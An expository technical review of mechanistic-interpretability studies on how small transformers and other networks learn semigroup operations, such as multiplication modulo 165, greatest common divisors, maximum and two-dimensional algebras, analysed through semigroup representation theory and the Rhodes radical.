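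The Clifford–Munn–Ponizovskii theorem lists the representations of a semigroup but does not cover training. The proof by He and colleagues about which features networks learn in training covers only groups. Experiments are needed to find out whether networks trained on operations without inverses learn the same kind of features.

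## Does a transformer trained on modular multiplication work this way?

Chen and colleagues trained a small transformer to multiply modulo 165 and found much of the predicted structure inside it. Within each J-class, the network's embedding uses only a few frequencies. Characters of the local groups account for 71% to 99% of the variance in the scores of candidates from the correct class. But the evidence is correlational, and the study does not establish how the network picks that class. Calculations in this section without a cited source are deduced from the published figures and the definitions.

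### The monoid extension

The monoid extension is the hypothesis that the network finds the J-class of the product and then applies GCR inside it. For a square-free modulus n, the greatest common divisor of a number with n determines the number's J-class. The classes of a and b determine the class of ab, because gcd(ab, n) is the least common multiple of gcd(a, n) and gcd(b, n). Each candidate c in the class of ab then receives the score

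score(c) = Σ χ(abc\*), summed over the characters χ that the network has learned for this class.

Here c\* is the local inverse of c, meaning its inverse within the maximal subgroup containing c. The GCR formula is the same, but with c⁻¹ in place of c\*. If c = ab, then abc\* is the local identity, where the characters are largest.

For example, 4 · 3 = 12 modulo 15. The greatest common divisors of 4 and 3 with 15 are 1 and 3, and their least common multiple is 3, so the product lies in the class {3, 6, 9, 12}. The identity of this class is 6. The powers of 12 are 12, 9, 3 and 6, so a representation can send 12 to a rotation by 90°, 9 to 180°, 3 to 270° and 6 to no rotation. The candidates then score as follows:

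| Candidate c | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local inverse c\* | 12 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 · 3 · c\* modulo 15 | 9 | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Rotation | 180° | 90° | 270° | 0° |
| Score (trace) | −2 | 0 | 0 | **2** |

The factor 4 is outside the class, but multiplying it by the local identity gives 6 · 4 = 9, which is inside. The calculation can therefore use 9 in place of 4, and 9 · 3 is again 12. It can also use 9 in place of 14, so 14 · 3 has the same answer as 4 · 3.

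### The trained networks

Chen and colleagues used the same one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues used for addition. Its input is a, b and an equals sign, and it gives its answer at the equals sign's position. Its embedding has 128 dimensions. Four attention heads copy information from a and b to the equals sign, and a layer of 512 ReLU neurons processes the result before the readout.

The main network was trained with weight decay for 25,000 epochs on 30% of the 27,225 products modulo 165. Another 30% were used for validation. Like the addition network, it grokked.

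The modulus 165 = 3 · 5 · 11 has eight J-classes. Chen and colleagues also trained networks on 143 = 11 · 13 and 154 = 2 · 7 · 11, which are also square-free, and on the prime 113, which has only two J-classes, {0} and the set of non-zero numbers.

### Frequencies within each class

A Fourier transform of the embedding in numerical order shows some periodic bands, but they do not line up with the J-classes. Chen and colleagues therefore rearranged the embedding before transforming it:

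1. Sort the numbers by their greatest common divisor with 165, which gives one block for each J-class.
2. Within each block, order the numbers by their coordinates in the local group.
3. Apply a Fourier transform along each coordinate.
4. Measure how much of the block's variance the strongest frequencies explain.

The ten numbers whose greatest common divisor with 165 is 15 need only one coordinate. Starting at the local identity, 45, and multiplying repeatedly by 90 gives

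45, 90, 15, 30, 60, 120, 75, 150, 135, 105,

and then 45 again. A feature that rises and falls smoothly along this cycle looks irregular in numerical order. The class with greatest common divisor 3 needs a grid of 4 by 10, and the invertible numbers need one of 2 by 4 by 10.

Once the classes are fixed, the group structure leaves little freedom in how to order the numbers, so the rearranging is unlikely to produce a simple spectrum by itself. Using a different generator in place of 90 would change the order but only relabel the frequencies, so the number of strong frequencies would stay the same.

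The table gives results for the five classes that Chen and colleagues analysed this way. The last column is the share that the same number of frequencies would explain if all frequencies were equally strong.

| Greatest common divisor with 165 | Key frequencies | All frequencies | Variance explained | Share if all were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 79 | 97.0% | 10% |
| 3 | 7 | 39 | 96.8% | 18% |
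| 5 | 5 | 19 | 95.0% | 26% |
| 11 | 4 | 7 | 99.1% | 57% |
| 15 | 4 | 9 | 94.3% | 44% |

The result is most striking for the invertible numbers, where eight of 79 frequencies explain nearly everything. It is less informative for the class of 11, which has only seven frequencies. Chen and colleagues left out the classes of 33, 55 and 165 because these have at most four numbers, and all their frequencies matter about equally.

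When the modulus is prime and 0 is left out, the first step is unnecessary and the second orders the numbers by discrete logarithm, as in Nguyen's study of multiplication modulo 113. The four key frequencies in that study were 2, 8, 47 and 56. The component at frequency 56 is +1 for squares modulo 113 and −1 for non-squares. Nguyen found four to seven key frequencies for each of ten primes between 59 and 113, and the same mechanism in about 80% of random starts modulo 113. These results support the method for a single group, but they do not cover cases where some numbers have no inverse.

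Chen and colleagues also checked whether the numbers in a J-class lie close to a low-dimensional subspace of the embedding. They counted the principal components, the directions of greatest variation, needed to explain 95% of the class's variance. Each J-class needed substantially fewer components than random sets of the same size.

This comparison is not by itself evidence for characters. Suppose an embedding added three arbitrary vectors, one each for the remainders modulo 3, 5 and 11. The eight numbers in the class of 11 all have remainder 0 modulo 11, and they take only two remainders modulo 3 and four modulo 5. Their embeddings would therefore vary in at most four dimensions, while those of eight random numbers could vary in seven. The concentration of energy in a few frequencies is better evidence, because arbitrary vectors would not produce it.

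### One set of frequencies for each prime

Different classes share some frequencies. In one neuron that Chen and colleagues examined, the classes of 3 and 5 have the same active frequencies along the coordinate for remainders modulo 11. Chen and colleagues call this reuse "atomic factorization" and also hypothesize that the network builds the features of large classes from those of smaller ones.

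Much of this reuse follows from the representation theory. If a network learned a single character of the remainder modulo 11, that character's frequency would appear in the classes of 1, 3, 5 and 15 without the network copying anything from one class to another.

What the theorem leaves open is which characters the network learns. The 80 invertible numbers have 79 non-trivial characters. Thirteen of them depend on the remainder modulo a single prime, and the other 66 combine at least two primes. The reported counts suggest that the network uses only single-prime characters:

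- The class of 15 has four key frequencies, and all of them must come from remainders modulo 11.
- The class of 3 has seven, so three more come from remainders modulo 5. These are all the non-trivial characters modulo 5.
- Modulo 3 there is only one non-trivial character, the sign.

These numbers predict the other three counts. The class of 5 should have 1 + 4 = 5 key frequencies, the class of 11 should have 1 + 3 = 4, and the invertible numbers should have 1 + 3 + 4 = 8. All three match the table. The match is indirect evidence, because the counts do not identify the frequencies and depend on the cutoff between strong and weak frequencies.

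If the counts reflect single-prime characters, the network has a circuit much like the compact one that handles each prime separately. Its characters take up eight real dimensions: one for the sign modulo 3, three for the characters modulo 5, and four for two planes of sines and cosines modulo 11. Tests for divisibility by 3, 5 and 11 would add three more, for a total of 11. Across ten random initializations with modulus 165, it took 9 to 11 principal components, 10 on average, to explain 95% of the embedding's variance, which is about the number this circuit would require.

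The analysis does not test the theory's prediction that a character of the remainder modulo 11 should be zero on multiples of 11. Every number in the class of 11 has remainder 0, so any function of that remainder is constant there, whether or not it is zero. A Fourier transform of that class alone includes a constant feature in the average, so testing the prediction requires comparing the feature's size across classes.

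### What the attention heads do

The monoid extension requires some part of the network to find the class of the product. Chen and colleagues suggest that attention contributes to this step. An attention head gives each input a weight that depends on the inputs and copies information from them through a fixed matrix.

The attention weight from the equals sign to a was measured for every pair of inputs. When the inputs were sorted by J-class, the weights of head 0 formed blocks whose edges fell at the boundaries between classes. The other three heads had finer periodic patterns, which could carry information about positions within a class. In further runs, the details changed with the random initialization and the modulus, but the coarse blocks remained.

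Four directions account for 95% of the variance of head 0's fixed matrix, and eight account for more than 99.9%, although the matrix could copy 32 independent directions. Chen and colleagues compared this small space with the subspace that each class occupies in the embedding. The two align well, with cosines of at least 0.8, for eight directions in the case of the invertible numbers and seven in the case of the class of 3, and then the alignment drops sharply. These counts match the number of key frequencies for each class.

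Chen and colleagues interpret the matrix as a projection that keeps the inputs within the subspace of the output's class. The low rank supports a weaker conclusion. Because the matrix is the same for every pair of inputs, it cannot select the class of 3 for one pair and the class of 11 for another. Only the weights change. The equals sign pays almost no attention to itself, so the head's output is close to

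w · (copied part of a) + (1 − w) · (copied part of b),

where w is the attention to a. Changing w shifts the balance between the two inputs but does not remove any direction from what the head copies. The blocks show that the balance depends on the classes of the inputs, and the neurons could use this information. If the network does suppress the features of wrong classes, most of that work must happen after the attention layer.

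Another possible explanation for the alignment, and a simpler one, is that head 0 passes on all eight dimensions of the single-prime characters, whatever the class of the answer, since eight directions are just enough to cover them. Chen and colleagues note that the subspaces of different classes must overlap if they all align with the same small space. This overlap fits characters shared between classes better than it fits a separate representation for each class.

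A network can learn multiplication with zero divisors without attention. Chen and colleagues trained a version that joins the embeddings of a and b end to end and passes them straight to the 512 neurons. It generalised faster than the transformer and performed equally well. They suggest that joining the embeddings lets the neurons identify the class without attention. The transformer may still use attention for this.

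The neurons must also combine the two inputs into features of the product. Their activity forms blocks aligned with the J-classes, with periodic patterns inside the blocks. Chen and colleagues did not work out how individual neurons carry out the multiplication.

### How well characters predict the scores

The most direct test of the formula uses the network's output. For each pair of inputs, Chen and colleagues computed the characters of abc\* for every candidate c in the correct class, using only the key frequencies from the embedding. They then used linear regression to fit the network's scores to these values.

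| Greatest common divisor of the product with 165 | Candidates compared | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 71.2% |
| 3 | 40 | 76.5% |
| 5 | 20 | 86.9% |
| 11 | 8 | 86.8% |
| 15 | 10 | 95.2% |
| 33 | 4 | 80.2% |
| 55 | 2 | 99.4% |

The class with the best fit, which contains 55 and 110, is also the easiest to fit. It has only two candidates, and the sign character is 1 for the right one and −1 for the wrong one. Any network that scores the right candidate higher by a nearly constant margin will therefore fit this pattern almost perfectly, however it computes the answer. Small classes don't always fit well, though, as the class of 33 has four candidates and reaches only 80.2%.

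The invertible numbers are the hardest test, because a few characters must account for the scores of 80 candidates. The characters explain 71.2% of the variance in those scores, which is good evidence that the scores contain them, but more than a quarter of the variance is unexplained. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network may also scale the characters nonlinearly, distort the waves or make corrections for particular classes. The fit is weaker than for addition modulo 113 (95%) and permutations of five objects (84.8%), although the tasks and fitting procedures differ.

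Chen and colleagues report this fit only for the modulus 165. In their further runs, they analyze the embedding, attention and neurons but not the scores, so it is unclear whether characters predict the output equally well for other moduli or for other random initializations with modulus 165.

### How the network chooses the class

The regression compares only candidates within the correct class, so it leaves out competition between classes, the feature that distinguishes multiplication modulo 165 from multiplication in a group.

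Suppose that the product is 2, which is invertible. The local identity of the class of 3 is 111, and 111 · 2 is 57 modulo 165. Inside their own class, the local characters therefore give 57 the highest possible score. Each of the other lower classes also has a candidate of this kind:

| Greatest common divisor with 165 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 15 | 33 | 55 | 165 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local identity | 111 | 100 | 121 | 45 | 66 | 55 | 0 |
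| Candidate with the highest local score | 57 | 35 | 77 | 90 | 132 | 110 | 0 |

To answer 2, the network must give 2 a higher score than all seven of these candidates. A gate, negative terms in the readout and larger weights for higher classes would give them different scores, but the regression covers only the 80 invertible candidates. The blocks in the attention and the neurons show that the network contains information about the classes, but not that it uses this information to lower the scores of candidates from other classes.

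The circuit that handles each prime separately would solve this problem without choosing among eight classes. The numbers 57 and 2 have the same remainders modulo 5 and 11, but 57 is a multiple of 3 and 2 is not, so the comparison modulo 3 favours 2. A network with this circuit would still show blocks when its inputs are sorted by J-class, because each J-class consists of the numbers divisible by the same primes.

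The published results fit this circuit at least as well as the monoid extension. Both use characters and local inverses, and both predict the same frequencies within each class. They differ in whether the network determines the class as a whole before it scores candidates. The scores of candidates such as 57 could help distinguish them. A candidate that is wrong modulo only one prime should still score fairly well if the network makes separate comparisons, but no better than other candidates outside the correct class if it uses a complete gate.

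### Missing interventions

Chen and colleagues state that their evidence is only correlational. A feature can match the theory closely without affecting the answer, for example if the network computes the answer another way and later layers don't use the feature. The researchers plan to delete parts of the network's internal activity, or replace them with activity from other inputs, and see how the answers change.

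Some research on groups has gone further by testing its explanations with interventions. Nanda and colleagues and Chughtai and colleagues both removed the features they had identified and measured how much worse the networks performed. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) used causal experiments to test each property of the circuit they proposed for networks trained on permutations of five and six objects. They still concluded that it is very hard to be confident about such explanations, even for a task as simple as group multiplication. Nguyen's study of multiplication modulo a prime, like that of Chen and colleagues, reports no interventions.

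Chen and colleagues have released code that reproduces their main results. Their group, the Math AI Lab at the University of Washington, does not seem to have published a later study with the planned experiments. The lab's *Research* page lists the paper, which was a spotlight at a 2026 workshop on mechanistic interpretability, but no sequel. None of the 14 autumn 2026 projects on its *All projects* page continues the work. According to the lab's *spring 2026* project list, the study showed that transformers handle zero divisors by dividing their inputs into local regions, but the paper presents this only as a hypothesis that its results support.

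## What have networks trained on other operations shown?

Few studies have done for other operations without inverses what Chen and colleagues did for multiplication modulo 165. Networks have learned greatest common divisors, maxima and products in small algebras, but researchers have mostly studied the networks' answers rather than their weights. Researchers did trace the circuit for the maximum, and it compares sizes instead of multiplying representations. Calculations without a cited source are again deductions from the definitions and the published figures.

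### Greatest common divisors

In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained four-layer transformers to find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers up to one million. Each network read the numbers and wrote its answer as digits in a fixed base. In base 10, the best network answered 84.7% of random pairs correctly but got only 13 of the GCDs from 1 to 100 right. The accuracy was high because small GCDs are common. About 61% of random pairs have GCD 1.

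The wrong answers followed a rule. Each network behaved as if it had a list of possible answers and chose the largest number on the list that divides both inputs. In base 10, the list up to 100 consisted of the products of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 with 1, 5 or 25. This gives, for example:

| True GCD | 7 | 15 | 24 | 30 | 32 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's answer | 1 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 16 | 4 |

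Charton found the rule from inputs and outputs alone, using about 1,000 test pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100. Pairs with the same GCD received the same answer 99.9% of the time.

The list of GCDs that the networks predicted correctly grew in sudden steps during training. Around epoch 50, a network using base 30 learned the GCDs 25, 50, 75 and 100 together. Primes that do not divide the base took much longer. One network using base 1000 went from 0.2% to 93% accuracy on pairs with GCD 3 within five epochs, after about 100 epochs without visible progress. Training on more small numbers and more large GCDs raised the best result to 91 of the first 100 GCDs.

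These results fit the divisibility tests that representation theory predicts, although this link is an inference, since Charton does not discuss representations. A network that can perform only some of the tests must give the same answer to all pairs with the same test results. If it can test only for divisors of 400, it cannot tell GCDs of 1, 3, 7 and 9 apart, nor GCDs of 2, 6 and 14. The best single answer for each such set of GCDs is its most common member, which is also its smallest. For a pair with GCD k, this answer is the greatest common divisor of k and 400, which reproduces the base-10 rule for every k up to 100. Learning to test for divisibility by 3 splits the existing sets, so several multiples of 3 become possible answers at the same time.

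When Charton made all GCDs from 1 to 100 equally common in training, the base-10 networks still formed the same groups, but their answers for each group changed from epoch to epoch. For pairs whose GCD shares no factor with 10, the answer was 1 at epoch 266, usually 19 or 11 at epoch 267, 73 at epoch 268 and 7 at epoch 269. Accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% in a single epoch, although the network was still separating the groups. Divisibility tests would produce this pattern, because they identify the group without favouring any of its members. The pattern did not last in base 1000, where one network eventually gave 18 different answers within the largest group.

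Only a network's internal features, not its answers, could show whether it multiplies the results of separate divisibility tests. Charton suggests that in base 2 the network counts the zeros at the end of each number and uses the smaller count. For example, 8 is 1000 and 12 is 1100 in base 2, so the counts are 3 and 2 and the answer is 2² = 4. Separate tests for divisibility by 2, 4 and 8 would give the same answer, but a network that counts zeros could store a single number instead of a result for each test.

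The digits also make the task easier than Chen and colleagues'. In base 10, the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5. Chen and colleagues' network received each number as an arbitrary symbol and had to learn from the multiplication table which numbers share a factor.

Later work still judges GCD networks by their answers. *Emergent properties with repeated examples* (2024) counts how many GCDs up to 100 a network predicts correctly, as Charton did. *Int2Int* (2025), a public package for training transformers on mathematics, uses GCD as its first worked example. No later study seems to have looked for the divisibility tests in a network's weights.

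### Maximum

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had one attention head and no ReLU layer. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

The attention head gives each input number a score that rises by about 1.24 when the number rises by 1. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and scales them into weights that add up to 1, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it. The head copies the inputs in proportion to their weights, and the readout selects the one with the strongest signal. By these figures, 50 gets about 53% of the weight when the inputs are 50, 49, 49 and 49, and more than 99% when they are 50, 45, 45 and 45.

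The weights support this explanation. Gross and colleagues split the matrix that produces the attention scores into independent components and found that the largest was about 620 times as large as the next. This component rises with the input number and hardly depends on anything else. Removing the part of the scores that depends on an input's position left the accuracy essentially unchanged.

Gross and colleagues also used the explanation to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy. Their proofs assume that anything the explanation leaves out lowers accuracy as much as possible. One proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3% and took about 2²⁵ arithmetic operations, compared with 2⁴⁷ for checking every input. Proofs that relied on more of the explanation were shorter but mostly guaranteed 70% or less, because small unexplained errors add up in the worst case. The explanation therefore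 captures the main computation but misses some details.

The attention head in this circuit gives each number a single score and compares the scores. It does not multiply the results of the tests "is x at most t?", which are the irreducible representations of maximum. A weighted sum of these tests would still fit the scores perfectly, as it would for an embedding that stores each number as a single coordinate, so a good fit would wrongly suggest that the circuit multiplies the test results.

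Copying also works only because the maximum is always one of the inputs. The same circuit could not find the GCD of 4 and 6, because the answer, 2, is not one of the inputs. Maximum and GCD are both semilattice operations, and the Clifford–Munn–Ponizovskii theorem applies to both in the same way, but a network can use copying as a shortcut only for the maximum.

Two later studies suggest that this shortcut depends closely on picking only the largest value. *InfoFlow* (2026) finds that training two-layer transformers does not make it easier to recover which token received the second-highest attention score. *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), includes recurrent networks trained to locate the second-largest number among inputs they read one at a time. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough if estimates based on the weights of one such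 network, with 432 parameters, could match random sampling.

### Multiplication in two-dimensional algebras

In *Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau tested how associativity, commutativity and an identity element affect learning. Most of their experiments used algebras whose elements are pairs of numbers modulo 7, so each algebra has 49 elements. Pairs add coordinate by coordinate, and multiplication distributes over addition. The products of two basis vectors e₁ and e₂ therefore determine all other products:

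eᵢeⱼ = Cᵢⱼ₁e₁ + Cᵢⱼ₂e₂.

The eight numbers Cᵢⱼₖ form the algebra's structure tensor. In the complex numbers modulo 7, for example, e₁ is 1 and e₂ is i, with i · i = −1, which is 6 modulo 7, so (2 + i)(3 + i) = 5 + 5i.

Any choice of the eight numbers gives an algebra, so there are 7⁸ = 5,764,801 structure tensors. Notsawo and colleagues sorted them as follows, using "unit" for an identity element:

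| Associative? | Commutative? | Unit? | Reported number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 996 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1,741 |
| Yes | No | No | 96 |
| No | Yes | No | 114,912 |
| No | No | No | 5,647,056 |

If the product is associative, the 49 elements form a semigroup under multiplication. They never form a group, because 0 times anything is 0.

The researchers drew ten tensors from each category and trained networks on between 20% and 90% of the 2,401 products. Each element was an arbitrary symbol, as in the group experiments. The networks learned associative, commutative algebras without a unit most easily, with the shortest training times and lowest final test losses. Associative, non-commutative algebras came next, and the other three categories were almost indistinguishable.

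#### Why were these algebras easy?

Notsawo and colleagues explain the result through representations. Any representation of an algebra with a unit must send the unit to the identity matrix. Without a unit, this condition does not apply, so more sets of matrices qualify and there are more solutions that training can find. Commutativity further reduces the number of equations the matrices must satisfy.

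The experiments do not test this explanation, and it is incomplete. One of the extra solutions sends every element to zero, which cannot help a network predict products. Another is the regular representation, in which each element acts by multiplying all the others, but associative algebras with a unit also have this representation.

The reported counts also cast doubt on the categories. Any of the 48 non-zero vectors can be the unit. Once the unit is fixed, the square of one other basis vector determines the whole product, and this square can be any of the 49 elements. This gives 48 · 49 = 2,352 tensors with a unit, all associative and commutative, but the published count is 996. The two associative, commutative categories together contain 2,737 tensors, which is the correct total, so 1,356 of the 1,741 tensors in the "no unit" category, or 78%, actually have a unit. If the experiments used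 the same sorting, about eight of the ten algebras in the easiest category probably have one.

A simpler explanation for the order of difficulty is that some tables repeat themselves. In suitable coordinates, every associative, commutative algebra that truly lacks a unit has one of these products:

- (a, b)(c, d) = (0, 0)
- (a, b)(c, d) = (ac, 0)
- (a, b)(c, d) = (0, ac)

The numbers b and d do not affect the product, so the 2,401 entries contain at most 49 different cases. In the associative, non-commutative algebras, one factor only multiplies the other by a number from 0 to 6, which leaves 7 · 49 = 343 cases. A unit prevents such repetition by making every row different, since the row for each element x contains x in the unit's column.

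This explanation fits another finding in the paper, that networks learned more slowly when the products spanned more dimensions. It would also account for why the easiest category was easiest, if a few very repetitive algebras lowered the average. Testing the explanation would require re-sorting the algebras and comparing those with equally repetitive tables.

#### The probe for algebra-like features

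Notsawo and colleagues also tested whether a network's features combine as the elements of the algebra do. They fitted a bilinear map, which is linear in each factor separately, to predict the features of the product uv from those of u as a left factor and v as a right factor. The predictions were poor before the network generalised and improved sharply when it did. When training data were scarce, better predictions were associated with higher test accuracy.

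This result came from the complex numbers modulo 7, which are nearly a group under multiplication. Because −1 has no square root modulo 7, every non-zero element has an inverse, and the 48 non-zero elements form a cyclic group. Relabelling them by discrete logarithm would turn their multiplication into addition modulo 48. The probe therefore does not show what happens when many elements have no inverse.

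The bilinear map did not have to be matrix multiplication. The researchers did not reverse-engineer a circuit or test whether the network relied on the features. The fit in the transformer's embedding layer barely changed during training, and the researchers suspect this was because the network used the same table for its inputs and outputs.

Two other experiments would be better places to look for the blocks that semigroup theory predicts. In these, networks learned to multiply 2 × 2 matrices modulo 3 and upper triangular matrices (with zeros below the diagonal) modulo 5, and generalised some time after memorising the training data. The complex semigroup algebra of the 81 matrices modulo 3 is semisimple. The plane modulo 3 has four lines through the origin, and the maximal subgroup for matrices of rank 1 has two elements, so the rank 1 matrices give two irreducible representations of dimension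 4. The published experiments do not test whether either appears in the network.

In a follow-up, *From Symmetry to Invariance*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) point out that Notsawo and colleagues used the same coordinates in training and testing. Zhang and Zhang instead trained networks to multiply in the field of 8 elements across different coordinate systems, called bases. The networks multiplied almost perfectly in bases held out from training, but only with a fixed procedure that converted each basis to a standard form. The held-out bases had the same multiplication tables as bases seen in training, so the test did not involve new tables.

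### Networks that work with many semigroups

The experiments so far train a network on one fixed operation. *A Neural Network for Semigroups* (Balzin and Shminke, 2021) instead trained a network to complete the multiplication tables of different five-element semigroups. There are 183,732 such tables, but only 1,160 semigroups if one ignores the names of the elements and the order of multiplication. The network was trained on tables from a tenth of these 1,160 semigroups, with half of the 25 entries erased, and tested on semigroups not used in training.

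The network's loss function measured how far its completed table was from being associative. The network produced an associative table in 82% of tests but recovered the original table in only 15%, because a half-filled table can have several associative completions. Training the network to reproduce the original table instead gave worse results on both measures, 58% and 10%. Balzin and Shminke did not analyse the circuit. Their results show that a network can learn to satisfy the associative law across many tables, but not that it represents the elements by matrices.

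Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, did investigate the mechanisms. They trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of up to 200 products, drawn from groups with at most ten elements and written with 16 letters. Each sequence used a new assignment of letters to elements. The letter k could be the identity in one sequence and a rotation in the next, so the embedding could not store a fixed matrix for it. The network had to infer each product from the other products in the sequence.

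#### What the transformer learned

If the product had appeared earlier in the sequence, the network copied its answer. If only the reversed product had appeared, the network copied that product's answer, even in groups where order matters and the copied answer could therefore be wrong. A single attention head did most of the copying. Transferring that head's activity from a sequence that contained the answer raised the probability of the correct letter by 0.91 on average.

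To study other methods, the researchers removed both the product and its reverse from the sequence. They found two:

- **Recognising the identity.** One attention head favours both letters in the question, and another suppresses the letter that has acted as the identity elsewhere. The other letter remains as the answer.
- **Cancellation.** The network keeps track of which letters belong to the same group, then excludes answers that have already appeared in the same row or column of its table. In a group of three letters k, m and t, for example, mk = m and mm = t leave only k for mt.

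Interventions support both mechanisms. Adding one direction to the network's internal activity made it answer with a letter from the question in 99.2% of cases where neither letter was the identity. For cancellation, the researchers found a 16-dimensional subspace that carries the set of letters in the group. Replacing its contents with those from another sequence changed the answer as predicted in 99.8% of cases.

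Associativity played a smaller part. The researchers built sequences in which the answer could be found from three known products using associativity. The network's accuracy on these was at most 66%, and it fell to 40% when the sequence contained 200 products. This ability also appeared last in training. A network that multiplied matrices of a representation should do better, since the product rule for representations matches associativity.

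#### Results beyond groups

Todd and colleagues then tested the same network, trained only on groups, on other structures. A quasigroup has a table in which every row and column is a rearrangement of the elements, but it need not be associative. A magma is a set with any operation at all. The results below are for questions whose answers the network could not copy:

| Structure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
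| Groups of eight elements not used in training | Nearly perfect |
| Semigroup | Nearly perfect with enough products |
| Quasigroup | At most 50%, with 200 products |
| Quasigroup, when cancellation leaves one answer | Up to 100%, with about 50 products |
| Magma | Near zero |

The semigroup result is surprising because cancellation fails in semigroups. For example, the maximum of 3 and 1 is 3, so cancellation would rule out 3 as the maximum of 3 and 2, even though 3 is correct. The network must therefore have used another method or overridden cancellation, but Todd and colleagues do not identify how it did so.

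The answers may have been easy to guess, because semigroup tables can be very repetitive. In one five-element example that Balzin and Shminke print, 20 of the 25 entries are the same element, so always guessing that element would be right 80% of the time. High accuracy on a semigroup is weak evidence of algebraic reasoning unless it clearly exceeds the accuracy of such guessing.

### What remains without associativity

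Non-associative operations have no faithful representation, but networks can still learn them if their tables have some other regularity.

For the quasigroups in *In-Context Algebra*, this regularity was cancellation. The network applied it as well as it did in groups, although its training data included no quasigroups that were not groups. When cancellation left several candidates, associativity could not narrow them down, because these quasigroups were not associative. A magma may have no regularity at all, in which case no method could reliably infer the missing entries from the known ones.

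In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for networks trained on a single Latin square, which is the table of a quasigroup. They consider the solutions that fit the training entries with the smallest weights, which weight decay favours. As the tables grow, all these solutions generalise from partial data for commutative groups, but this becomes rare for random Latin squares. It is therefore not enough for reliable generalisation that every row and column is a rearrangement of the same symbols.

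But the regularity can be something other than associativity. In the experiments on two-dimensional algebras, networks learned the non-associative categories about as easily as the associative algebras labelled as having a unit. In all these algebras, multiplication distributes over addition, so four products of basis vectors determine the other 2,397 products. A network that learned the coordinates and the distributive rule could fill in the table without using associativity.

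The regularity of other non-associative operations comes from a group. *Grokking* (2022) opens with an example of grokking on division modulo 97, which is not associative but becomes multiplication when each divisor is replaced by its inverse. *Learning words in groups* studies more complicated expressions, such as aba and a²b. Across eight reported combinations of group, expression and network, median test accuracy ranged from 92% to 100% after training on 50% to 80% of the table.

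These networks still use representations of the underlying group, but a, b and the candidate answer c need not all share the same one, as they do in GCR. When a occurs twice in an expression, it can need a different representation. Under addition modulo p, for example, a²b becomes 2a + b, and the score cos(w(2a + b − c)) uses frequency 2w for a but w for b and c. *Learning words in groups* decomposes each operation into triples of representations, one each for a, b and c, and shows that many possible triples contribute nothing. The trained weights usually concentrated on a small set of the remaining triples.

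## What do irreducible representations fail to see?

Two different elements of a semigroup can have the same matrix in every irreducible representation. A network whose features come only from these representations cannot distinguish such elements, because it always gives them the same score. Such elements exist in the flip-flop, in multiplication modulo any number with a repeated prime factor, and in more than 99% of the semigroups with eight, nine or ten elements. Larger representations that do not split into irreducible ones can separate them. Statements below without a named source are deductions from the definitions and the cited theorems.

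### The Rhodes radical

Every irreducible representation sends the radical to zero, so if the difference s − t of two elements lies in the radical, s and t have the same matrix in every irreducible representation. The Rhodes radical is the relation that links all such pairs. John Rhodes described it for the complex numbers, and Almeida, Margolis and colleagues extended his result to every field in *Representation theory of finite semigroups, semigroup radicals and formal language theory*.

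Over the complex numbers, the Rhodes radical merges as many elements as possible under three rules:

- Merging respects multiplication. If s merges with t, then xs merges with xt and sx with tx, for every x.
- Two different elements of the same group inside the semigroup never merge.
- Two different idempotents e and f never merge if ef = fe = e.

The same rules hold over the real numbers, which networks use as weights.

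The third rule holds because every element of the radical has some power equal to zero. If idempotents e and f satisfy ef = fe = e, then (f − e)² = f − e, so no power of f − e is zero unless e = f. But if ef = e and fe = f, then (e − f)² = e − e − f + f = 0. Almeida and colleagues use differences of this kind to show that merging can go as far as the rules allow.

Their results also give a test that uses only the multiplication table. Two elements s and t merge exactly when, for every regular J-class J and all x and y in J, the products xsy and xty are either equal or both outside J. Finding the whole radical is harder because it involves checking whether matrices over group algebras are invertible.

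The dimension of the radical does not give the number of merging elements. For the 27 maps from three points to themselves, the radical has dimension 7, but only the three constant maps merge. The 18 maps with a two-point image still have different matrices, although their J-class loses five dimensions. A readout can therefore identify each of them. Let v(s) be the list of all matrix entries of s in the irreducible representations, taken as real numbers, and let

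score(c) = v(c) · v(ab) − ½ |v(c)|².

This score is highest for the candidate whose list is closest to the list of ab. The right answer therefore scores higher than every other element unless one of them has exactly the same list. Missing dimensions rule out an exact inverse Fourier transform, but they don't force a network to make mistakes unless different elements share a list.

### The stored bit of a flip-flop

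The flip-flop has two irreducible representations. One sends all three operations to 1. The other sends "keep" to 1 and both writes to 0. They show whether an operation overwrites the memory, but not which bit it writes.

The same problem arises with the carry in column addition. The irreducible representations pick out the digit pairs that pass the carry on, but they don't distinguish pairs that set the carry to 0 from pairs that set it to 1.

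A representation by 2 × 2 matrices separates the two writes:

| Operation | Matrix | Effect on the column (x, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | (1 0; 0 1) | (x, 1) |
| Write 0 | (0 0; 0 1) | (0, 1) |
| Write 1 | (0 1; 0 1) | (1, 1) |

If x is the stored bit, each matrix updates it correctly. All three matrices have the form (k b; 0 1), where k is 1 for "keep" and 0 for a write, and b is 1 only for "write 1". With the later operation on the left, the product is

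(k₂ b₂; 0 1)(k₁ b₁; 0 1) = (k₂k₁ k₂b₁ + b₂; 0 1).

If the later operation is a write, then k₂ = 0 and the earlier bit b₁ disappears.

This representation preserves the horizontal axis but does not split. Any other preserved line would contain a vector (x, 1). "Write 0" sends this vector to (0, 1) and "write 1" sends it to (1, 1). No line through the origin contains both of these vectors.

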